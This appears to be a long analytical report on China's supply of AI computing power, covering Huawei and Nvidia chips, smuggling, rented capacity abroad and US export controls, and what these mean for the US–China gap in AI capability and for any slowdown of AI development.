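The argument that low spending held back Chinese chip production is weaker. If Tencent and Alibaba had ordered more Ascends in 2023, Huawei might have expanded earlier and fixed its software sooner. But Huawei relied on foreign dies and memory at the time, and large orders would not have given SMIC the machines it couldn't buy. The state was also already paying for new factories.

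By 2025, several companies had more cash than they could spend on chips. In the third quarter of that year, Tencent (2025) reported capital expenditure of only 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier. It had 58.5 billion yuan of free cash flow and spent more on its own shares than on new equipment. Tencent said at the time that chip shortages were slowing the growth of its cloud business, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. That is evidence against the explanation Jinduan would give, that Tencent didn't care enough about AI.

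Tencent's explanation is plausible because its spare cash was so large compared with the supply of chips. Its 58.5 billion yuan from a single quarter would have bought 975,000 of Huawei's most common chip, the 950PR, at 60,000 yuan each. Huawei hopes to make 750,000 of them in all of 2026.

A year later, Tencent's quarterly capital expenditure had risen more than sixfold, to 81.4 billion yuan. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to World Journal's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣*. This is roughly what McGuire predicted when he argued that Chinese companies would spend much more as soon as they could get chips.

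But attitudes also changed. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, warned in March 2025 that American companies were investing too much in AI. By November, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, was dismissing talk of a bubble and planning to invest aggressively, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Tencent's leaders have since called the change AI is bringing a matter of life and death. Some of the increase in 2026 probably comes from this new determination and some from higher prices, so not all of it is evidence that chips were the only obstacle before.

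Tencent's record budget weakens Jinduan's case, because the company still expects the American restrictions of November 2026 to slow the training of its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent says it can run finished models on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. But training is harder, and Tencent can't prevent the slowdown by spending more in China.

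### Who would run short of cash if chips were plentiful

Alibaba and Tencent are already spending more than they bring in:

| Company | Capital expenditure | Cash flow or profit | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, third quarter of 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan | Free cash flow of −34.5 billion yuan | 487.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments |
| Tencent, third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 billion yuan | Free cash flow of −69.1 billion yuan | Net debt of 13.7 billion yuan |
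| Baidu, second quarter of 2026 | 11.4 billion yuan | Net profit of 2.3 billion yuan | – |
| ByteDance, plan for 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Profit of about $50 billion in 2025 | – |

The figure for Alibaba's capital expenditure comes from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Moody's thinks the large companies in China and the United States have enough cash to keep spending heavily for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit.

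If chips became plentiful and Alibaba doubled its capital expenditure, it would lose about 85 billion yuan a quarter. Its cash and liquid investments would last less than a year and a half, even if it set nothing aside to repay its debts. It might not be able to raise much more by selling new shares, because its share price fell about 40% in 2026 and it is already promising investors that it will be disciplined and return to positive free cash flow.

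Tencent is in a stronger position. Without the prepayments, its normal business still brings in more than it spends. If it doubled its capital expenditure, it would lose about 65 billion yuan a quarter, but it could cover that by selling some of its shares in other listed companies or borrowing against them. Those shares were worth 800.8 billion yuan in September 2025, and Tencent has little net debt.

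If ByteDance doubled its plan to $140 billion, it would have to find most of the money from sources other than profit. Its cash flow is probably higher than its profit, because depreciation on equipment it has already paid for reduces profit but not cash. But it would still need tens of billions of dollars from lenders or investors. Baidu is the weakest of the four, since its capital expenditure is already about five times its profit.

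Cheaper chips would let all of these companies add computing power without raising their budgets. If the price of a 950PR fell from 80,000 yuan to the 60,000 it cost in January, the same money would buy a third more chips.

Tencent expects its capital expenditure to stay near the current level through 2027 and then fall gradually from 2028. SMIC's co-chief executive expects the chip shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028, so Tencent may start to cut its budget just as chips become easier to buy. Tencent may only be saying this to reassure investors. But if it does plan to cut spending, its own caution could by then limit its computing power more than the supply of chips does.

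## Foreign chips: purchases, smuggling and rented capacity abroad

Chinese companies also use chips made abroad. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that in 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China and Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, models weakened for the Chinese market. Even a million H20s, the weaker of the two, would have had about twice the computing power of all those Ascends.

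Since then, both governments have restricted the legal trade. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia chips from smugglers or rent them in other countries, but nobody has reliable totals for either.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in its financial year to January 2025, about 13% of its revenue, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Sales of its H20 chip stopped in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, Nvidia said it would get licences, but it sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter.

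In August 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, especially for work linked to the government or national security, and to explain any decision to buy Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones. The officials suspected that the H20 could track its users, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). In September, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip that complied with American rules, and to cancel existing orders.

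In December 2025, President Trump offered China the much more powerful H200, and BIS set the conditions in January 2026. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, which were subject to a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

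Beijing held back again in January 2026, when it reportedly urged some companies to pause their H200 purchases, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

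Nvidia therefore delivered very few. In its quarter to July, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without explanation that the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

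The $2.4 billion may have bought roughly 64,000 to 96,000 chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was therefore about $300,000, or $37,500 for each chip and its share of the server, which gives the lower figure. Nvidia probably charged less, because it doesn't usually supply the whole server. The higher figure applies if it charged a third less.

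Either number fits CNA's report that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. But Nvidia has not said how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

### The chips in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so 600,000 of them would have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

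The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed licences to send them there. Perhaps Nvidia still owns the chips, a server maker bought them somewhere else, or the two sources are wrong.

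If they are roughly right, the lack of Beijing's permission, rather than American export controls, is keeping these chips out of Chinese data centres. Washington had allowed the sales, and buyers on the unofficial market were paying far more than a year earlier.

### What IDC's 678,000 chips could be

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips for the first half of 2026, but Baptista and Pan's report of the count doesn't break it down by product. Licensed H200 sales can explain only a small part of the total, because Nvidia sold its $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in a quarter that began after the count ended.

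Many of the cards in IDC's figure were probably weaker ones that Nvidia can still sell in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million of one such card, the RTX PRO 5500, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia designed it for workstations, but the companies want it to run finished models. If IDC counted similar cards, its figure would be compatible with Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of China's data-centre market had fallen to almost nothing.

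The type of chip matters more than the number. If all 678,000 chips were as weak as the H20, they would have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. If all were B300s, which the United States bans from China, they would have that of about 1.7 million. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, because banned chips are so expensive in China.

### Smuggled chips

Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers probably brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024. No comparable estimate exists for 2026, but investigators are looking at one case that could be larger.

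Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether anyone broke the rules by sending on servers or chips routed through Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, who is not related to him.

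The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links to a report that connects Alice Huang with more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, $7 billion would buy 175,000 chips, with the computing power of about 440,000 H100s. That is a high estimate of smuggled computing power, because older chips would provide less of it for the money. Some of the chips may also have stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers remotely.

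Some banned chips seem to get through. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that B300s turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

Prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. H200 prices vary more. In October 2026 a university procurement notice listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is well below the 750,000 yuan per chip that the server price implies, but much more than a year earlier. If smugglers were bringing in many hundreds of thousands of chips a year, prices should not have risen so fast.

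### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, American law did not fully bar Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot has apparently looked for computing capacity in Europe, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have allegedly trained models in South-East Asia. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a Chinese-owned data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese companies therefore seem to have rented from foreign owners instead of building their own large sites.

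The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new American rule on remote access would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, that would buy roughly 1.1 to 1.55 million B300s, equal in computing power to 2.8 to 3.9 million H100s.

Chinese companies would not have used all of these chips, because Nvidia has told its data-centre partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. If Chinese customers had used the remaining 49%, they would have had the equivalent of 1.4 to 1.9 million H100s, about as much as China's own chip industry makes in a year. This estimate may be too high, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment and some of the affected data centres may have few Chinese customers. Kress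 expects Nvidia to lose no revenue overall, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

| Source of chips | Period | Millions of H100-equivalents | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 2026 | 1.1–2.0 | Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, divided by Huawei's share of Chinese output |
| Licensed Hopper sales | August to October 2026 | 0.06–0.10 at most | Nvidia's revenue divided by an H200's price |
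| H200s held in Hong Kong | November 2026 | 0.6, not yet in use | Two unnamed sources |
| Sales linked to Alice Huang | Several years | Up to 0.44 | Reported sales divided by a B300's price |
| Rented abroad | 2027, without the new rule | Up to 1.4–1.9 | Jefferies' forecast and Nvidia's 51% requirement |

These figures cover different periods and may count some chips twice, so they can't be added up. They do suggest that by 2026 Chinese companies could get far more Nvidia computing power by renting it abroad than by importing licensed chips.

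The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, could remove most of that capacity. The rule counts data centres that share work as one towards its limit of about 760 H100s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a company can't train a large model on many small linked sites. It might still be able to rent small amounts of computing power at unconnected sites to run finished models.

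Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). This exemption should help ByteDance run its apps, which depend on such systems, but not train language models.

### If China could buy three million H200s

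McGuire's scenario, in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026, shows which limit would come after chips, although the conditions BIS set in January ruled out sales that large if the cap applies to the number of chips. China could then get at most one chip for every two that went to American customers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, so even if Nvidia sold only to Chinese and American customers, China would get under 2 million.

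Three million H200s would have the same 8-bit computing power as three million H100s, and more memory bandwidth. That computing power is 3.4 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and 1.5 to 2.7 times the output of the whole Chinese industry.

To estimate the cost, it makes sense to use the late-2025 price, because legal imports on this scale would bring down the price of scarce chips:

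3,000,000 × $37,500 ≈ $112 billion

This includes the servers but not the buildings or the network connecting the servers. Even the late-2025 price may have been inflated, because the H200 was still banned in China then.

An H200 draws about 700 watts, the same as an H100, or 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers, networking and cooling:

3,000,000 × 1.4 kW = 4.2 GW

4.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 37 billion kWh a year

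| | Three million H200s | China's own resources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3 million H100-equivalents | 1.1–2.0 million made in 2026 | 150–270% |
| Cost with servers | $112 billion | $140 billion of capital expenditure by leading technology companies in 2026 | 80% |
| Electricity | 37 billion kWh a year | About 500 billion kWh of extra consumption each year | 7% |

So money would become the next limit. The chips and servers would take four-fifths of the companies' 2026 budgets, and the companies would also have to pay for buildings, networks and the Ascends they have already ordered. At the October 2026 server price, the same chips would cost about $337 billion, more than twice the budget. China's electricity consumption, by contrast, normally grows by 37 billion kWh in less than four weeks.

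Local grids could still limit how many chips a company can run on one site. McGuire imagines Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each getting 750,000 H200s, and each possibly putting its chips on a single site. Each site would be nearly three times as large as the biggest AI data centre operating when he wrote, and would need just over 1 GW. The companies might therefore have to spread their chips over several sites while they waited for new substations.

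If Washington lifted its controls completely, Chinese companies could buy better chips and get more computing power for their money than the H200 calculation suggests. About 1.2 million B300s can perform as many operations per second as three million H200s. At Epoch AI's assumed price, the B300s would cost about $47 billion, or roughly $95 billion with servers and buildings, and they would need only 2.9 GW of power.

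Chinese companies do seem willing to spend. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent's orders for the RTX PRO 5500 were worth more than $35 billion, a quarter of the $140 billion, for a card much weaker than an H200. Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million of the cards, while Nvidia could reportedly make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027. One source told Reuters that partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they want, so the orders exaggerate demand, but they are hard to explain if Chinese companies don't want to invest in AI.

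### Computing power now or customers for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing limits chip imports to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, which slows Chinese AI companies today. The best argument for the limits is that American supplies are unreliable. Washington froze H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 less than a year after Trump approved its sale. A Chinese company that had planned to rely entirely on either chip would have lost its supplier.

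The protected chipmakers are also learning from their customers and growing fast. According to Global Times, MetaX's revenue rose by 367% in the third quarter of 2026 and Moore Threads' rose almost nineteenfold, though to only about 1.5 billion yuan each.

Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so keeping out foreign chips does little to increase its sales. Importing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would probably have lowered chip prices and Huawei's profits, but Huawei could still have sold almost every Ascend chip it made. The H200s would have added computing power equal to 30% to 55% of what Chinese chip factories produce in 2026.

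Chinese AI laboratories are short of computing power. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting users' daily demand took up the vast majority of the company's computing power and left little for research. He estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

Beijing's plan to allow some Nvidia H200s for training and keep Chinese chips for inference is a sensible compromise, because Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest at training. But if the best laboratories train on Nvidia chips, Huawei will get less practice with training.

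Beijing blocked most imports of the H200, apparently more to support Chinese chipmakers than to bargain. If it had refused the H20 only to get a better offer, as McGuire thought, it should have welcomed the H200. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia had also asked permission to sell, but Trump never agreed to those sales.

Beijing's limits on chip imports would make more sense once Chinese factories could make many more chips, because foreign chips would then take sales from Huawei. If Washington and Nvidia agreed to supply H200s, Beijing could let in a few hundred thousand a year until the shortage eases, perhaps in 2028, and few of Huawei's Ascend chips would go unsold.

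## What the limits imply for the race between the United States and China

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures, worked out from customs records in October 2026, include the chips that China makes for itself. The gap in installed chips is therefore about seven to one, but the gap in new production is much wider. In 2026, Nvidia is making about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei.

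The two ratios differ mainly because China owns many chips that Huawei didn't make. Chinese companies bought weakened Nvidia chips legally for years, and smugglers brought in better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power in China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ratios also differ because China has other chipmakers and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States.

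The United States' lead over China in installed AI computing power is growing. The United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China's past purchases also make up a smaller share of the world total each year. Quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the latest year's sales make up about 60% of everything sold so far. If China received 6% of the next year's sales, its share of the total would fall from 10% to less than 8%.

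Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, includes these in its forecast of China's computing power. According to ServerNews, IFP forecasts 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million rented, and 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. About 65% of the 2027 computing power would come from American-designed chips. IFP made the forecast before Washington restricted remote access in November. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, they would have about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027.

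### From a gap in chips to a gap in time

The computing power used to train a leading model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If nothing else affected how good a model is, a country's delay would follow from the size of the gap:

delay in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

A 25-fold gap would then put China 27 months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training as China, and that this would put China only about 13 months behind. A 16-fold gap equals 13 months only if whatever IFP is measuring grows about thirteenfold a year. IFP presumably counts better training methods, which let a laboratory get more out of each chip, as well as more chips.

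| Compute gap | Delay if only chips improve (4.2 times a year) | Delay if methods improve too (13 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (installed chips) | 16 months | 9 months |
| 16 times (IFP, training) | 23 months | 13 months |
| 25 times (Nvidia and Huawei's yearly output) | 27 months | 15 months |

The measured delay is shorter than any of these. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap staying between four and 14 months. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and gives more credit for hard ones. IFP's own figure is 6.5 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models.

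Stanford University's AI Index found an even smaller gap of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Heffernan gives the scores behind it, which come from Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often users prefer each model.

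How Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with American models also depends on the test. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot listed. But scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 measure vision or agent tasks, and none covers cybersecurity or biology. scaling01 puts K3 about a month and a half behind on a popular index of everyday usefulness, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. K3 did worse on hard mathematics than an American model seven months older. Heffernan reports that American and British government testers found it well behind the newest American models in cyber skills.

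### How Chinese laboratories keep up

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, though it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. Similarly, China can put enough chips into a few important training runs. Total American computing power also overstates what any one American laboratory has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the top laboratories.

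Training a leading Chinese model doesn't yet take a huge share of China's chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, though delays and failures could stretch this to 146 days. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it, and LongCat performs well below the leading models.

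Shared knowledge explains much of the rest. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model today can use methods that American laboratories didn't have when they last worked with that much computing power. This is why the delays in the last column of the table are so much shorter. Following is also easier because a laboratory that sees a rival succeed knows which approach to copy.

Chinese laboratories have become very good at saving computing power. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to train it. American laboratories can use the same technique, so it narrows the gap only if Chinese engineers use it better or American ones waste more of their computing power. Some American laboratories seem to waste a lot. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot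 used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and Kimi 145. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok speculative, but even if it is several times too high, xAI gained little from the extra computing power.

IFP gives most of the credit to distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation from American models cuts the 13-month delay by about half. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government rejects the accusation. Distillation surely helps, but IFP's estimate looks too high because it seems to credit distillation with the whole difference between the delay expected from computing power and the delay measured in tests. Concentrating chips, saving computing power and training for well-known tests would also shorten the measured delay.

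scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the timing of progress. From about August to October 2025, Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on one index, despite having fewer chips behind them. That would fit a surge in distillation. It would also fit several other explanations, including a lucky choice of laboratories, since the comparison covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese ones.

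Part of the American lead may also be hidden. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, warned in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they haven't released, according to eWeek. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Based on the trend in published scores, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in about March 2027. That would be 11 months after the announcement, nearly twice the delay that the same trend gives for China's existing models.

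### Where the shortage hurts

Limited computing power restricts Chinese laboratories most in their experiments. The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a new model, according to Cunningham. The rest goes on testing designs, training small versions and improving the model after the final run. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's latest chips could finish a K3-sized run in about five days instead of 49. A laboratory with those chips could test about ten ideas in the time its competitor takes to test one.

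The shortage of computing power affects what Chinese researchers attempt. At a conference in Beijing, Lin Junyang of Alibaba complained that serving users left little computing power for research. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%, eWeek reports. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, because Chinese companies have caught up quickly in other industries, such as electric cars. But he thought China also lacked the willingness to take risks on new ideas, which more chips alone wouldn't fix.

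Serving users takes many chips. DeepSeek reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Cunningham estimates could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4. That is probably enough for DeepSeek's own customers. But Tencent's WorkBuddy processes over 100 trillion tokens a day for about 10 million users. If its model needed as little computing power per token as DeepSeek's smaller one, WorkBuddy would take roughly 94,000 to 145,000 Huawei Ascend chips to run. Serving 100 million users at the same rate would take ten times as many, or between 60% and nearly all of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

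RAND thinks the American advantage in chips matters most for running AI systems at scale. If these systems can do office work or research, how much of it they can do for a country depends on how many chips it has to run them. China might build a model as good as any American one and still be able to run only a tenth as many copies.

The shortage also limits how many Chinese laboratories can compete. Cunningham estimates that developing a K3-sized model mainly on domestic chips would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would be enough for three to six such programmes if none were used for anything else. China's largest sites are probably also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7%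 of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's biggest AI data centre. Colossus 2 alone has about a quarter as much computing power as IFP thinks all Chinese companies can use.

### Whether decisive progress comes early or late

The United States would benefit most if the most important advances in AI came before 2028. Until then, a shortage of memory will probably hold Huawei back while American companies buy more computing power than ever. If AI systems also begin to do much of AI research, the country with more chips can run more of them, and an early lead could grow.

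CSIS expects China's strategy of gathering its chips in one place to hit a wall once a single training run needs millions of them. A rough calculation supports this. It starts with Cunningham's estimate of 50,000 chips for 49 days, increases the size of the run by McGuire's 4.2 times a year, and allows for the faster chips on Huawei's roadmap:

| Year | Size of run compared with Kimi K3 | Chips needed for 49 days | Huawei's projected output of such chips |
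|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 320,000 |
| 2028 | 18 | 245,000 Ascend 970s | 550,000 |
| 2030 | 311 | 2.2 million Ascend 980s | 3.0–4.5 million |

The last column converts Epoch AI's projections into chips. It uses the forecast that assumes only Chinese HBM for 2028 and the optimistic forecast for 2030. A single training run would need about a sixth of the year's output in 2026, nearly half in 2028 and at least half in 2030. Chinese companies could add older and foreign chips, and training runs may not keep growing this fast. But if they do, China's method of concentrating its chips on a few projects will work less well each year.

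China's prospects improve after 2030, when it might have its own EUV machines and when Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies in its Ascend chips. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because American companies will face worse power shortages by then. This is possible but far from the usual forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, assumes that China's share of the world's AI computing power, measured by the electricity the chips use, will rise only from about 11% to about 15% by 2031.

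Huawei has also missed an earlier target date for EUV. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei was allegedly aiming to make 5 nm chips with its own EUV machine by 2026, but SMIC still makes Huawei's 2026 chips with DUV machines. Americans who expect powerful AI by 2028 therefore have little reason to fear Chinese chip production. It's hard to predict which country will have more chips in the late 2030s, and anyone who expects powerful AI then should probably care more about which country's businesses learn to use AI well.

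### Whether export controls help or backfire

McGuire wants the controls to preserve the American lead in chips at home, but he also worries about data centres in other countries. Chinese cloud companies don't have enough chips to build large data centres abroad, which leaves the market to American companies. H200 sales would have let the Chinese companies compete there for the first time.

Critics think export controls strengthen Huawei by leaving Chinese developers little choice but to use its chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that Chinese chips and freely available Chinese models could eventually put China at the centre of global AI development. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao agrees with Huawei that its complete systems matter more than its individual chips. Cunningham thinks the controls slow Chinese developers and raise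 their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models rather than whether they can build them.

IFP replies that Beijing will create customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, so American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. Beijing's resistance to imports of the H20 and H200 suggests that IFP is right.

The critics have a better case against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers and helps it improve its software, whereas a ban on lithography machines or HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make without giving it customers. Huawei already sells all the Ascends it can produce, so for now it gains little from extra demand and loses a great deal from the lack of tools. IFP thinks Washington should also tighten the controls on tools by barring all exports to China of the better DUV machines.

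Poor enforcement has weakened the case for controls of any kind. RAND estimates that the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC through a shell company gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s, roughly what Huawei hopes to produce in 2026. RAND also says that the chip industry leaked the HBM restrictions in July 2024, five months before they took effect, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile. Controls that are delayed, leaked or evaded still give China a reason to build its own industry, but they don't deny it the parts it needs in the meantime.

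Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says Washington can bargain with China over the controls or enforce them strictly, but will probably do something in between. The middle course could be the worst of the three for a Chinese company trying to plan its purchases, and could give it good reason to buy from Huawei.

The case for the controls would weaken if teardowns of large numbers of Ascend 960DTs found Chinese HBM, or if a leading laboratory trained its best model on Ascends when it could have used Nvidia chips. It would strengthen if Chinese developers kept returning to Nvidia whenever they could, as Blablová and Rahman expected them to for training.

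Evidence about electricity would matter only if it showed that most new American chips were sitting idle for years for lack of power, because keeping the same chips out of China would then protect a much smaller lead. Free sales of the H200 would still be the best test of whether money limits China. If the chips went unsold, the controls would be depriving China of little computing power, while large orders would show how much it had been missing.

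### Whether the lead leaves room to slow down

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that China would catch up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". But in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for companies to pace their progress, and that month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

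*China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that Sacks's objection is weaker than it looks, because Chinese laboratories depend on American chips and models to keep up. For example, if American progress fell to half its normal speed and Chinese progress continued as before, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months. If American companies also blocked all distillation of their models, IFP's estimates imply that the lead would grow to about 13 months and would last more than two years with American progress at half speed.

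The real figure could be higher, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. American companies could also keep installing chips during a slowdown and use them to test models or serve customers. They could then speed up again faster than a rival that had spent those months short of memory.

A slowdown might instead give China time to solve its chip problems, depending on how long it lasts. A year's delay from 2026 would still fall within the period when Huawei's output is smallest compared with Nvidia's. A delay of five or ten years would push the decisive advances into a period for which nobody can predict Chinese chip production with much confidence. The measures that would give the United States more time, such as cutting off chips and blocking distillation, could also make Beijing less willing to slow down.

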